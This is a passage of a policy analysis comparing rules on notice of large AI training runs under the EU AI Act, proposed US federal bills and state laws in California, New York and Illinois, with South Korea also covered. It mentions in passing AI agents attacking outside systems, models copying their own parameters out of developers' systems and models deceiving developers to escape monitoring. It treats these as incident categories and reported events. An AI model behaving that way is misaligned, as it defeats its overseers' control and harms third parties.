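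The FRONTIER Act shows the problem most clearly. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", including work that had not led to a release. But the Secretary cannot stop a training run without knowing that it exists. Incident reports would not provide that notice, and if audits took place once a year, the 65-day example run could begin and end between two of them. The bill therefore risks giving the government power to intervene in training without the information it would need to do so, whereas Executive Order 14110 gave it information about training but no power to intervene.

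Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, although its emergency power is weaker. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. An early notice could help Commerce gather evidence for a court case.

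Another proposal covers work that a notice about a single training run would miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has published a framework under which companies would disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is pursuing a similar idea by reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. Her version would also expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. A disclosure about AI-assisted research would not have to mention a planned training run unless the law required it.

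Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but to enact a bill they will need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A bill that required only notice of large runs would avoid the licensing that his June order disclaimed, and would give the duty the basis in statute that it lacked in 2025. Most of the sponsors want much more than that. After a summer in which AI agents attacked outside systems, they have started with audits and shutdown powers, and could easily leave out the notice that officials would need to know when to use them.

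## What would change if the European Union raised its threshold

The European Union has the kind of notification duty that the United States lost in January 2025. But the AI Act ties this duty to the same threshold as its safety requirements, 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can change that threshold without a new law. If the Commission raised it, how Articles 51 to 55 of the Act refer to one another would determine whether providers still had to give notice of models between the old and new thresholds.

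### How the five articles fit together

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Training compute is therefore a proxy for the legal test, and the developer of a model above the threshold has the burden of proving that it lacks these capabilities.

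*Article 52*, on the same European Commission site, sets out the procedure for notice and rebuttal. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. It must keep a public list of systemic-risk models, leaving out trade secrets.

Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models of any size and mostly concern documentation and copyright. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds requirements on testing, risk reduction, security and incident reporting. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must secure the hardware as well as the model. The Commission counts cyberattacks on a model as serious incidents, and also cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

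Notification and the safety requirements therefore depend on the same classification. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to notify it or to meet their other duties. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a developer has to notify

A developer must notify without delay, and within two weeks, once its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before they start a large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, they must notify within two weeks of making it.

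For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run, a developer that finished its estimate on the day training began would have until day 14 of 65 to notify, about four days before the run passed 10^25 FLOP. If it made the estimate a month before training, it would have to notify before training began.

A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, even after release. Suppose it plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and later decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission once it knows this. It can't avoid the duty by calling the result a new model, because the Commission treats everything the same company does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's life.

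A notice to the European Commission can be short. The Commission mainly wants the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer calculated it, which is much less than the American Bureau of Industry and Security would have asked for in its follow-up questions. Developers submit documents through EU SEND, an online platform meant to keep them confidential. A European notice is expensive because of the requirements that come with it.

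Whatever the compute threshold, the duty falls only on companies that place models on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Internal use can still count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others. But a company that trained a large model purely for its own research, with no plans to sell it, might have a good argument for not notifying.

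### What smaller models owe

Models already below the threshold show what would be left after an increase. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much compute it used.

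Developers of models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. None of them has to tell the Commission about a training run.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask developers for the documentation, which covers the training process, computing resources and energy use. But developers must have it for models on the market, so the AI Office would normally see it only after training. It would also have many developers to ask. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models above 10^23 FLOP at 324 or more.

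Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, provided they publish the model's parameters, don't charge for it, and let anyone freely use, modify and share it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would extend it to open-source models between the old and new thresholds. The Commission would then lose the documents as well as the notices for those models.

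### Rebuttal compared with a higher number

Suppose the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 run expects its model to be well behind the most advanced ones. Under the present rules, it notifies the Commission and argues its case in the notification. It can use forecast benchmark scores if the model isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model is expected to use. Officials then judge whether the model is among the most advanced at that time, partly by how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The developer can't validly argue that planned safeguards will remove the risk, because a model that needs them still poses it.

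If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the safety requirements end when it informs the developer of its decision. Officials keep the notice and the supporting evidence, and probably learn more from them than they would from an ordinary notice. They can reopen the case if the facts change or the evidence turns out to be wrong.

If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, the same developer would not have sent a notification. Officials could still designate the model under Article 52, but they would have to find it and justify the designation themselves. The requirements would then apply only from the day they informed the developer. By contrast, when a developer's rebuttal fails, the requirements have applied since its model met the legal test.

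The table shows what a higher threshold would do to a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, assuming the Commission did not designate it.

| Article | Subject | After an increase to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Classification | The law no longer presumes high-impact capabilities |
| 52 | Notice, rebuttal and the public list | The developer sends no notice, on the Commission's reading, and the model leaves the list |
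| 53 | Documentation, copyright and training data | Most duties remain, but open-source developers need not keep the documentation |
| 54 | Representative in the EU | The duty remains, except for open-source developers |
| 55 | Evaluation, mitigation, security and incident reports | The duties end, unless the model proves to have high-impact capabilities |

The increase would also remove the notification duty for some companies that build on other developers' models. At present, a company that modifies a model with systemic risk, using more than a third of the original training compute, becomes responsible for the result and has to notify the Commission. If a second company used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train the example model further, it would exceed a third of the original compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. After an increase to 10^26, the original model would no longer be classed as having systemic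 risk, and the combined 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be too little to require notification.

Rebuttal has disadvantages for developers, though. The safety requirements still apply while officials consider the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the developer filed its arguments on the first day of training and waited 60 days for an answer, it would have to meet every safety requirement for nearly the whole run. A higher threshold would give it certainty from the start, without requiring it to reveal its forecasts. For a small company deciding whether to train a model at all, that certainty may matter more than the possibility of an exemption.

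### Whether the capability test would still require notice

Some developers below a raised threshold might still have to notify the Commission, because Article 52 ties the duty to high-impact capabilities rather than to an amount of compute. Read literally, it would require notice from any developer whose model matched the best in the world, however little compute the developer had used. Anthropic says that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, and those models would have high-impact capabilities almost by definition.

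The Commission reads the duty more narrowly. According to a footnote in its guidelines, only enough training compute or a large enough modification of a model with systemic risk can trigger a notice, unless the Commission changes the criteria. Recital 112 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives this reading some support because it refers to the requirements "that lead to the presumption", and compute is the main one. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still prefer the literal reading. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that relied on the footnote would run little risk of a fine.

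Even on the literal reading, the notices would be unreliable. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change as models improve. A developer would have to compare its unfinished model with rival models that were improving at the same time. It might honestly conclude that its model fell just short, and officials would have no number to check that conclusion against. It could also put off deciding until late in training, when tests are more informative, but this would make the notice less useful.

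The Commission could fix part of this through a delegated act, a measure that lets it amend specified details of a law. Article 51(3) allows it to add benchmarks and indicators as well as change the compute threshold. It could raise the threshold to 10^26 and also presume that any model above a given score on certain tests has high-impact capabilities. That would bring strong models trained efficiently back into scope. The two-week notification period would begin once the developer knew its model would reach the score, which could be before training if its forecasts were good enough. But proving what a company knew about a future test result would be much harder than checking a planned amount of compute. Less capable models between 10^25 and 10^26 would still go unreported.

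### Who wants to change the number

France called for an urgent review of the threshold before the duties applied. A government document dated 20 January 2025 asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August of that year, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). The document also called for a pause in new legislation and for measures to put European firms on an equal footing with large foreign ones.

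By July, France and Germany were both pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, also supported revising the threshold, together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that was easier to use. They may not have wanted a plain increase, and a good rebuttal process would keep the Commission better informed than an increase would.

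Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the threshold only when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Neither passage mentions relief for local firms. The growth of the largest training runs would be a better legal argument for a higher threshold. But gains in efficiency are an argument against raising it, because they let developers match the state of the art with less compute.

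The Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025, and wanted to keep this separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law. Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to a change by April 2026. The regulation that amended the AI Act that July seems not to have changed the threshold. The Commission's consolidated text, dated 27 July 2026, marks new and amended passages, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such marks. In that text, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP and the notice period is still two weeks.

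### How many models an increase would remove

A tenfold increase in mid-2025 would have excluded nearly every model then above the threshold, according to the best public count. In that count, Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and gave numerical estimates for 25 of them. The table applies different thresholds to those 25.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Examples that drop out at this step |
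|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | None |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 | GPT-4, Mistral Large 2 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B |
| 10^26 | 2 | GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 |

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would leave only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 on the list of 25. Mistral, a French company, was the only EU developer on that list. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have removed both of its models and kept about half the list, so exempting Mistral did not require a tenfold increase. This may not hold for Mistral's newer models.

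These counts are rough. Epoch AI worked out some figures from chips or training data, but had to infer others from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move many of the models in the table across one of the thresholds. The list also covers models worldwide, and the Act does not apply to those that are not on the European market.

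Comparing the medians in Kumar and Manning's forecast for the two thresholds suggests that a tenfold increase would have removed 38 of 45 models (84%) at the end of 2025, but would remove only 84 of 165 (51%) at the end of 2028. Many of the models in the 2028 count will be old by then. Among the 120 models released in the three years between, the increase would remove about 46, or 15 a year. If each notice took 20 hours, as in the earlier cost example, keeping those notices would take developers about 300 hours a year in total. The difference between two medians is only approximate, but the burden would still be small with three times as many models.

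Anthropic's disclosure suggests that raising the threshold could exclude more models than the forecast implies. If other leading developers also trained most of their 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, fewer models than forecast have passed that level, and a larger share are in the range that a higher threshold would no longer cover.

Raising the threshold would shorten the list only temporarily. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80 models. It assumed that the compute used in the largest runs would grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 18 months. Kumar and Manning's projection uses the same database, so its broad agreement with Epoch AI's is not independent confirmation.

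### Whether information requests could replace notice

Officials could still question developers who no longer had to notify them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists the Commission's powers besides fines, which include requesting information and access to a model for evaluation. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses risk management with developers. It has held these since 2025.

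A request can cover much more than a notice. Officials could ask a company about its security, its tests or how its staff use unreleased models. They could also ask the largest developers every few months what they plan to train, and for those companies the answers might be as useful as notices.

Without notices, the Commission would have difficulty knowing which other companies to ask. It would have to look for large models much as Epoch AI does, by searching leaderboards and announcements after release. Even after an extensive search, Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of 8 of the 33 models it found, and it could not confidently place 22 more above or below 10^25. Each developer could have settled the question by reporting one figure. A new company in the middle of its first large training run would not appear on any leaderboard.

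Regular requests might also face legal problems. The European Commission's guidelines describe requests as a way to enforce developers' duties. If the threshold rose to 10^26, officials could still ask whether a particular run was below it, or ask for the documentation that developers of smaller models must provide. But if they demanded advance notice of every run above 10^25, they would appear to be using requests to restore a duty that the Commission had removed by delegated act, and a developer could reasonably ask which of its obligations the request was meant to check.

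Voluntary commitments could fill some of the gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out ways to comply with the Act, and developers may sign up to its commitments for models with systemic risk even if their own models have none. A company that fell below a new threshold could therefore keep reporting. But the companies most likely to volunteer are established ones that already talk to the AI Office, so the Commission would learn little about newcomers.

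Requests are more useful after notification. If the AI Office had received a notice of the example run, it would know whom to ask and could time its questions to the training schedule. It could then concentrate on the few developers whose answers mattered.

### What separate thresholds would require

The Commission cannot set separate thresholds for notification and safety requirements by delegated act. Article 51(3) lets it change the numbers and indicators that classify a model, and Article 52(4) lets it revise the criteria for designation. Neither lets it change the rule in Article 52(1) that makes notification depend on classification. Whatever threshold it chose, the same models would be subject to both notification and the safety requirements. Separating the two would require the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

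The amendment could be short. A new paragraph in Article 52 might require developers to notify the Commission before starting a pre-training run they expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and state that the notice does not by itself classify the model. The threshold in Article 51(2) could then rise to 10^26 FLOP for the safety requirements alone. The new paragraph would need its own updating power, so that a later delegated act could change one threshold without changing the other. It would also have to cover open-source developers, provide for fines, and let the AI Office ask follow-up questions about runs between the two thresholds.

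Legislators would also have to decide who has to give notice. If the duty applied only to companies that meant to put the model on the EU market, a developer could wait until training was over to decide whether to release the model there. If it applied to every large training run in the world, the EU would be claiming authority over companies that might never do business there. As a compromise, the duty could cover any company that already sells a general-purpose model in the EU and anyone training one there. This would still miss a foreign newcomer until it entered the EU market.

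The obvious time to add a separate notification duty was the summer of 2026, when the EU was already amending the Act. Reopening the Act so soon would be politically difficult, especially for governments that have asked for a pause in legislation. Raising the threshold by delegated act is easier, so an increase is more likely to come without a separate notification duty.

The Commission could achieve part of what a higher threshold would by keeping the threshold at 10^25 and making rebuttal quicker. It could revise its guidelines to include benchmark scores below which it would normally accept a developer's arguments, and set itself a deadline of a few weeks to decide. The example developer would then submit its compute estimate and forecast scores on one form, and might get an answer early in the training run. On Kumar and Manning's medians, the Commission would receive about 15 such forms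 a year for models between 10^25 and 10^26, if every developer applied.

The Act reserves rebuttal for exceptional cases, so a procedure that released almost every model below 10^26 FLOP would be hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. But the procedure would distinguish between models that a higher threshold would treat alike. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP could be exempted from the safety requirements if it were well behind the frontier, while one that matched the best models available would remain subject to them.

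## Laws that give different developers different duties

California, New York and Illinois classify developers by training compute and then by revenue. Companies that exceed only the compute threshold have lighter duties than companies that exceed both thresholds. This design lets a legislature spare smaller developers the heavier duties without raising the compute threshold. However, none of the three laws specifically requires a developer to report that a training run has begun. New York and Illinois will require registration starting in January 2027, but only from companies with high revenue, which officials could probably identify without it.

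### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a general model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which avoids the ambiguity about training stages in the federal rule proposed in 2024. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

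Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or loss of control.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties above $500 million in revenue |
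|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Publish a short report with the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risk management | Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing the risk, and review it every year |
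| Internal use of models | None | Send the state a summary of any risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | None |
| Employees who raise concerns | Do not silence or punish them | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties for violating these duties | None under the main penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

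The provision in the last row weakens the lower tier as a source of information. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the main penalty clause covers only large developers. This comes close to permanently suspending enforcement against smaller companies, although employees can still sue over retaliation.

California does not require developers to report that training has begun. Its definition of a frontier developer would suit such a duty well, because a company meets it by starting a run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. But the first document the company must publish is the report that accompanies a model's release, and that report need not include the compute. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as release. If a company completed a 58-day run and then tested the model for four months, the state might learn of the model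 about six months after training began.

Large developers' quarterly summaries might reveal a model earlier, but these cover risks from internal use, so they would normally come after most of the training. Incident reports are even less likely to reveal a training run. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Since nobody was hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, it would have counted only if it met the fourth definition.

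A California clause intended to prevent duplicate reporting could also leave the state with less information. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to California's own, even if the federal rule does not require reports to California. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule would then comply with state law without informing the state.

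### How SB 53 became narrower

Amendments to SB 53 in 2025 added a $100 million revenue threshold to the existing compute test so that the bill would not overburden smaller companies, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

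Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They narrowed some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm, and replaced public disclosure of internal risk assessments with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services.

These changes had different effects on the information the state receives. Raising the revenue line moved a company with $300 million in revenue to the lower tier, where it no longer had to write a framework or send quarterly summaries but still had to publish release reports and report incidents. Narrowing the definition of an incident reduced what developers had to report, whatever their revenue. The bill also stopped covering models below the compute threshold, such as the one from the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run.

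Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates every year. This makes the threshold more stable than the European one, which the Commission can change by delegated act. It also makes California slower to respond if developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, because the threshold can't be lowered until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it.

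### What the first recommendations may propose

The department's first recommendations on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer are due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from companies, academics and others. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training starts whether the law will cover it.

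Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would fit these instructions. The EU already uses that number, and no federal law currently sets a competing one. The department has a reason to act because Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and SB 53's release duties apply model by model. A company can be a large frontier developer because of one very large model and need no release report for its smaller ones, even if some of those advance the frontier.

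The effect on startups would be modest as long as the revenue threshold stayed in place. A startup that did the 3.6 × 10^25 run would have to publish the short report at release, report critical incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but it would not have to write a framework or summarise its risk assessments. A large company that trained the same model would have to meet both tiers of duties.

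The department could also propose replacing the revenue test. Under SB 53, the definition of large developers should cover "well-resourced" ones, so the test could instead use spending or money raised from investors. A definition based on capabilities would be less suitable, because a company could not know before training how its model would perform.

None of these changes would create a duty to notify. The department's task is to recommend definitions, and a legislature that adopted its advice and nothing more would still not hear about most models until their release.

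In November 2026, California published a separate set of recommendations that goes further, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written by a state agency with outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists its proposals, which include independent testing, incident reports within 48 hours and a power to shut down dangerous systems. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, but the list does not include notice of a training run.

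Licensed verification organisations might partly fill this gap. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes recommended requirements under which verifiers would assess a model continuously throughout its development and give the state their unredacted findings. A verifier inside a company would probably know about a large run and could mention it in those findings. But the state would still have to identify the company before a verifier could start work there. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them.

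### Registration of developers in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) requires registration, which identifies a company, whereas notice identifies a training run. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical.

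The main addition is a disclosure statement. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large frontier developer must file one with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details, and information about its owners if it is privately held. Large developers also pay a share of the department's cost of administering these disclosures.

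Companies have to file before developing a model, so officials can receive the statement before training begins. But the statement describes the developer rather than the training run, so a company that registered in January and started training a much larger model in March would have told officials nothing about the new model. It is also unclear whether training in another state counts as developing a model "in New York", though a company that already offers a frontier model there would have to register anyway.

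A new office in the department will run the system. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office may adopt rules to implement the law. The office might use this power to ask for more information, including about planned runs, but developers could object that such a rule creates a new duty instead of implementing an existing one. The same objection would apply if the office tried to change the compute threshold or revenue line by rule.

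### Registration and audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text from before the governor signed the bill, uses the same 10^26 and $500 million tests as California. From January 2027, it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency.

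The Illinois statement lists the company's business names, offices and significant owners, and three contacts who can answer officials' questions. Developers have to renew it every year, and sooner if the information changes materially or they transfer ownership of a model. The agency publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

Named contacts would help in an emergency, when officials may need to reach a developer within hours, but a list of companies contains little information about their training runs. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet the Californian definition, which Illinois shares. Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Even if those companies trained most of them, an official with the list would not know when each run started or how large it was.

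Brookings also says that no model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so its estimate of five to eight seems to depend mainly on which companies have enough revenue and are likely to train models of that size. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that outside analysts thought a few models had already reached that level, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 count included two.

Illinois may be able to use its registration requirement to get notice of training runs. Under the engrossed text, the statement must contain all the information that the agency requires, and developers must renew it after any material change. If the agency asked for a list of planned and current runs above 10^26 FLOP, starting another such run would arguably be a material change, and the developer would have to file again. A developer could object that the law specifies what the statement must contain and does not include training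 runs. An explicit clause on training runs would avoid that dispute.

The penalty for not registering is small for companies of this size. The agency can charge $1,000 for each day without a statement. Over a 58-day training run that costs about $140 million, the penalty would total $58,000, less than 0.05% of the run's cost. The Attorney General might also be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Large companies have other reasons to comply, including their reputations, but the daily penalty alone would not deter one that wanted to keep its activities secret.

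#### Annual audits from 2028

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements on risk frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures.

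The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

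Illinois's annual audits address a weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identifies in California's law. SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check whether they keep them, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. But because each company writes its own framework, a developer with modest commitments could easily pass an Illinois audit.

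Two California laws signed in September 2026 regulate who may audit AI systems for compliance with state law but don't require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors will have to register with the state by 2029, or sooner if officials bring the deadline forward. California could then have a public register of AI auditors but still no public register of frontier developers.

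An auditor who reviews how a company manages its models would probably learn about its large training runs. The state might not learn about them, because the company can redact trade secrets from the report, which comes only once a year. Audits and notices could work well together if the state gave auditors the notices and asked them to look for runs the company had failed to report.

### South Korea's grace period

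South Korea relaxed enforcement of its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, without removing the act's duties. A presidential decree sets the compute threshold for the safety duties at 10^26 FLOP, and a system must also meet other criteria before they apply. Developers of qualifying systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

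Developers still have to submit their results during the grace period, and officials can use them to see how companies interpret the rules. Officials receive less information if companies use the time to delay compliance. The submission differs from notice of a training run because it describes how a developer has managed risk. A company could satisfy the duty without announcing that it had started to train its next model.

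The four laws differ most in who has to come forward and who can change the threshold.

| Law | Developers the government can identify | When it can identify them | What those developers must do | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Any above 10^26 FLOP that releases a model or reports an incident, and large ones through their summaries | Usually at release | Publish release reports and report incidents; large developers must also manage risk under a published framework | The legislature, with annual advice from the Department of Technology |
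| New York's RAISE Act | Large ones that register | Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state | Register, publish frameworks and release reports, and report incidents within 72 hours | Probably only the legislature, though a state office can make implementing rules |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large ones that register, whose names the state publishes | Before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state | Much the same as in New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | The legislature, with recommendations from the emergency management agency from 2029 |
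| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Those above 10^26 FLOP that meet the other criteria | When they submit their results | Manage risk throughout a system's life and report the results to the ministry | The government, by presidential decree |

### Companies that a revenue line leaves out

New York and Illinois require only the companies that already have the most duties to register. A company below the revenue threshold doesn't have to register in either state, even if it trains a model as large as OpenAI's largest. Supporters of separate thresholds instead want the least demanding duty to cover the most developers.

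A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no revenue could spend about $140 million on a run of just over 10^26 FLOP. In California it would be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish a short report when it released the model, but it would not need a framework and would not face a fine under the main penalty clause. It would not have to register in New York or Illinois. Unless there was a reportable incident, officials in all three states might not learn of the run until the model's release.

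The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. If the laboratory earned $3 billion in its first year of sales, it would not become a large developer until the following January, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. The affiliate rule adds another company's revenue only if that company controls the laboratory or both have the same controlling owner. A wealthy investor with a minority stake would not normally bring the laboratory above the revenue threshold. An established manufacturer with $600 million in revenue and little AI income, however, would count as large as soon as it began a training run that it intended to take past 10^26 FLOP.

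It is unclear how many well-funded companies with low revenue train models this large, and these laws do not provide for collecting the figures that would show it. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then require further legislation. But the state would find it harder to tell when that legislation was needed if those companies did not have to report what they were training.

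A spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would remove the lag in a revenue test, but a developer that spent $300 million a year would still fall below their $1 billion threshold. Legislators could avoid choosing between revenue and spending by requiring notice from every developer above the compute threshold and applying the financial test only to the expensive duties.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Singer and colleagues, lists California's choice of whom to cover among the early design decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also notes that SB 53 has already inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois copied both of California's thresholds, so its law has the same gap for companies with low revenue. Some people involved in the report now work at organizations that will apply or follow the law. One contributor is at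 California's Office of Emergency Services and another is at Anthropic, while a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Shared definitions make it easier for a company to comply in several states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have often obstructed legislation even where governments broadly agree. A state that wanted earlier notice could therefore keep the common definitions for safety requirements and add a separate definition for notification.

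California could require notice of training runs with little new administration. The Office of Emergency Services must already provide a confidential channel for large developers' risk summaries, limit which staff can read them, and keep them exempt from public records requests. A short amendment could open that channel to every frontier developer and require notice before a run begins. To cover the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run, the amendment would need its own threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would also have to extend the penalty clause to smaller developers, since the state is least likely to know about them.

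## What happened when other regulators separated notice from approval

No AI law has been in force long enough, or applied openly enough, to show what a government loses when developers stop sending notices. The record on merger control is better. In 2001 the United States more than tripled the minimum size of deals that companies had to report, without changing which deals were legal. Regulators of clinical trials, genetically modified organisms and telecoms have tried requiring notice but not approval in some cases, which is closer to what supporters of separate thresholds want.

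### Notice in US merger control

For decades after Congress banned mergers that harm competition, rivals merged quietly and hoped their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time officials found out. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival, the government's challenge took 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times, as Stapp (2019) recounts in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*.

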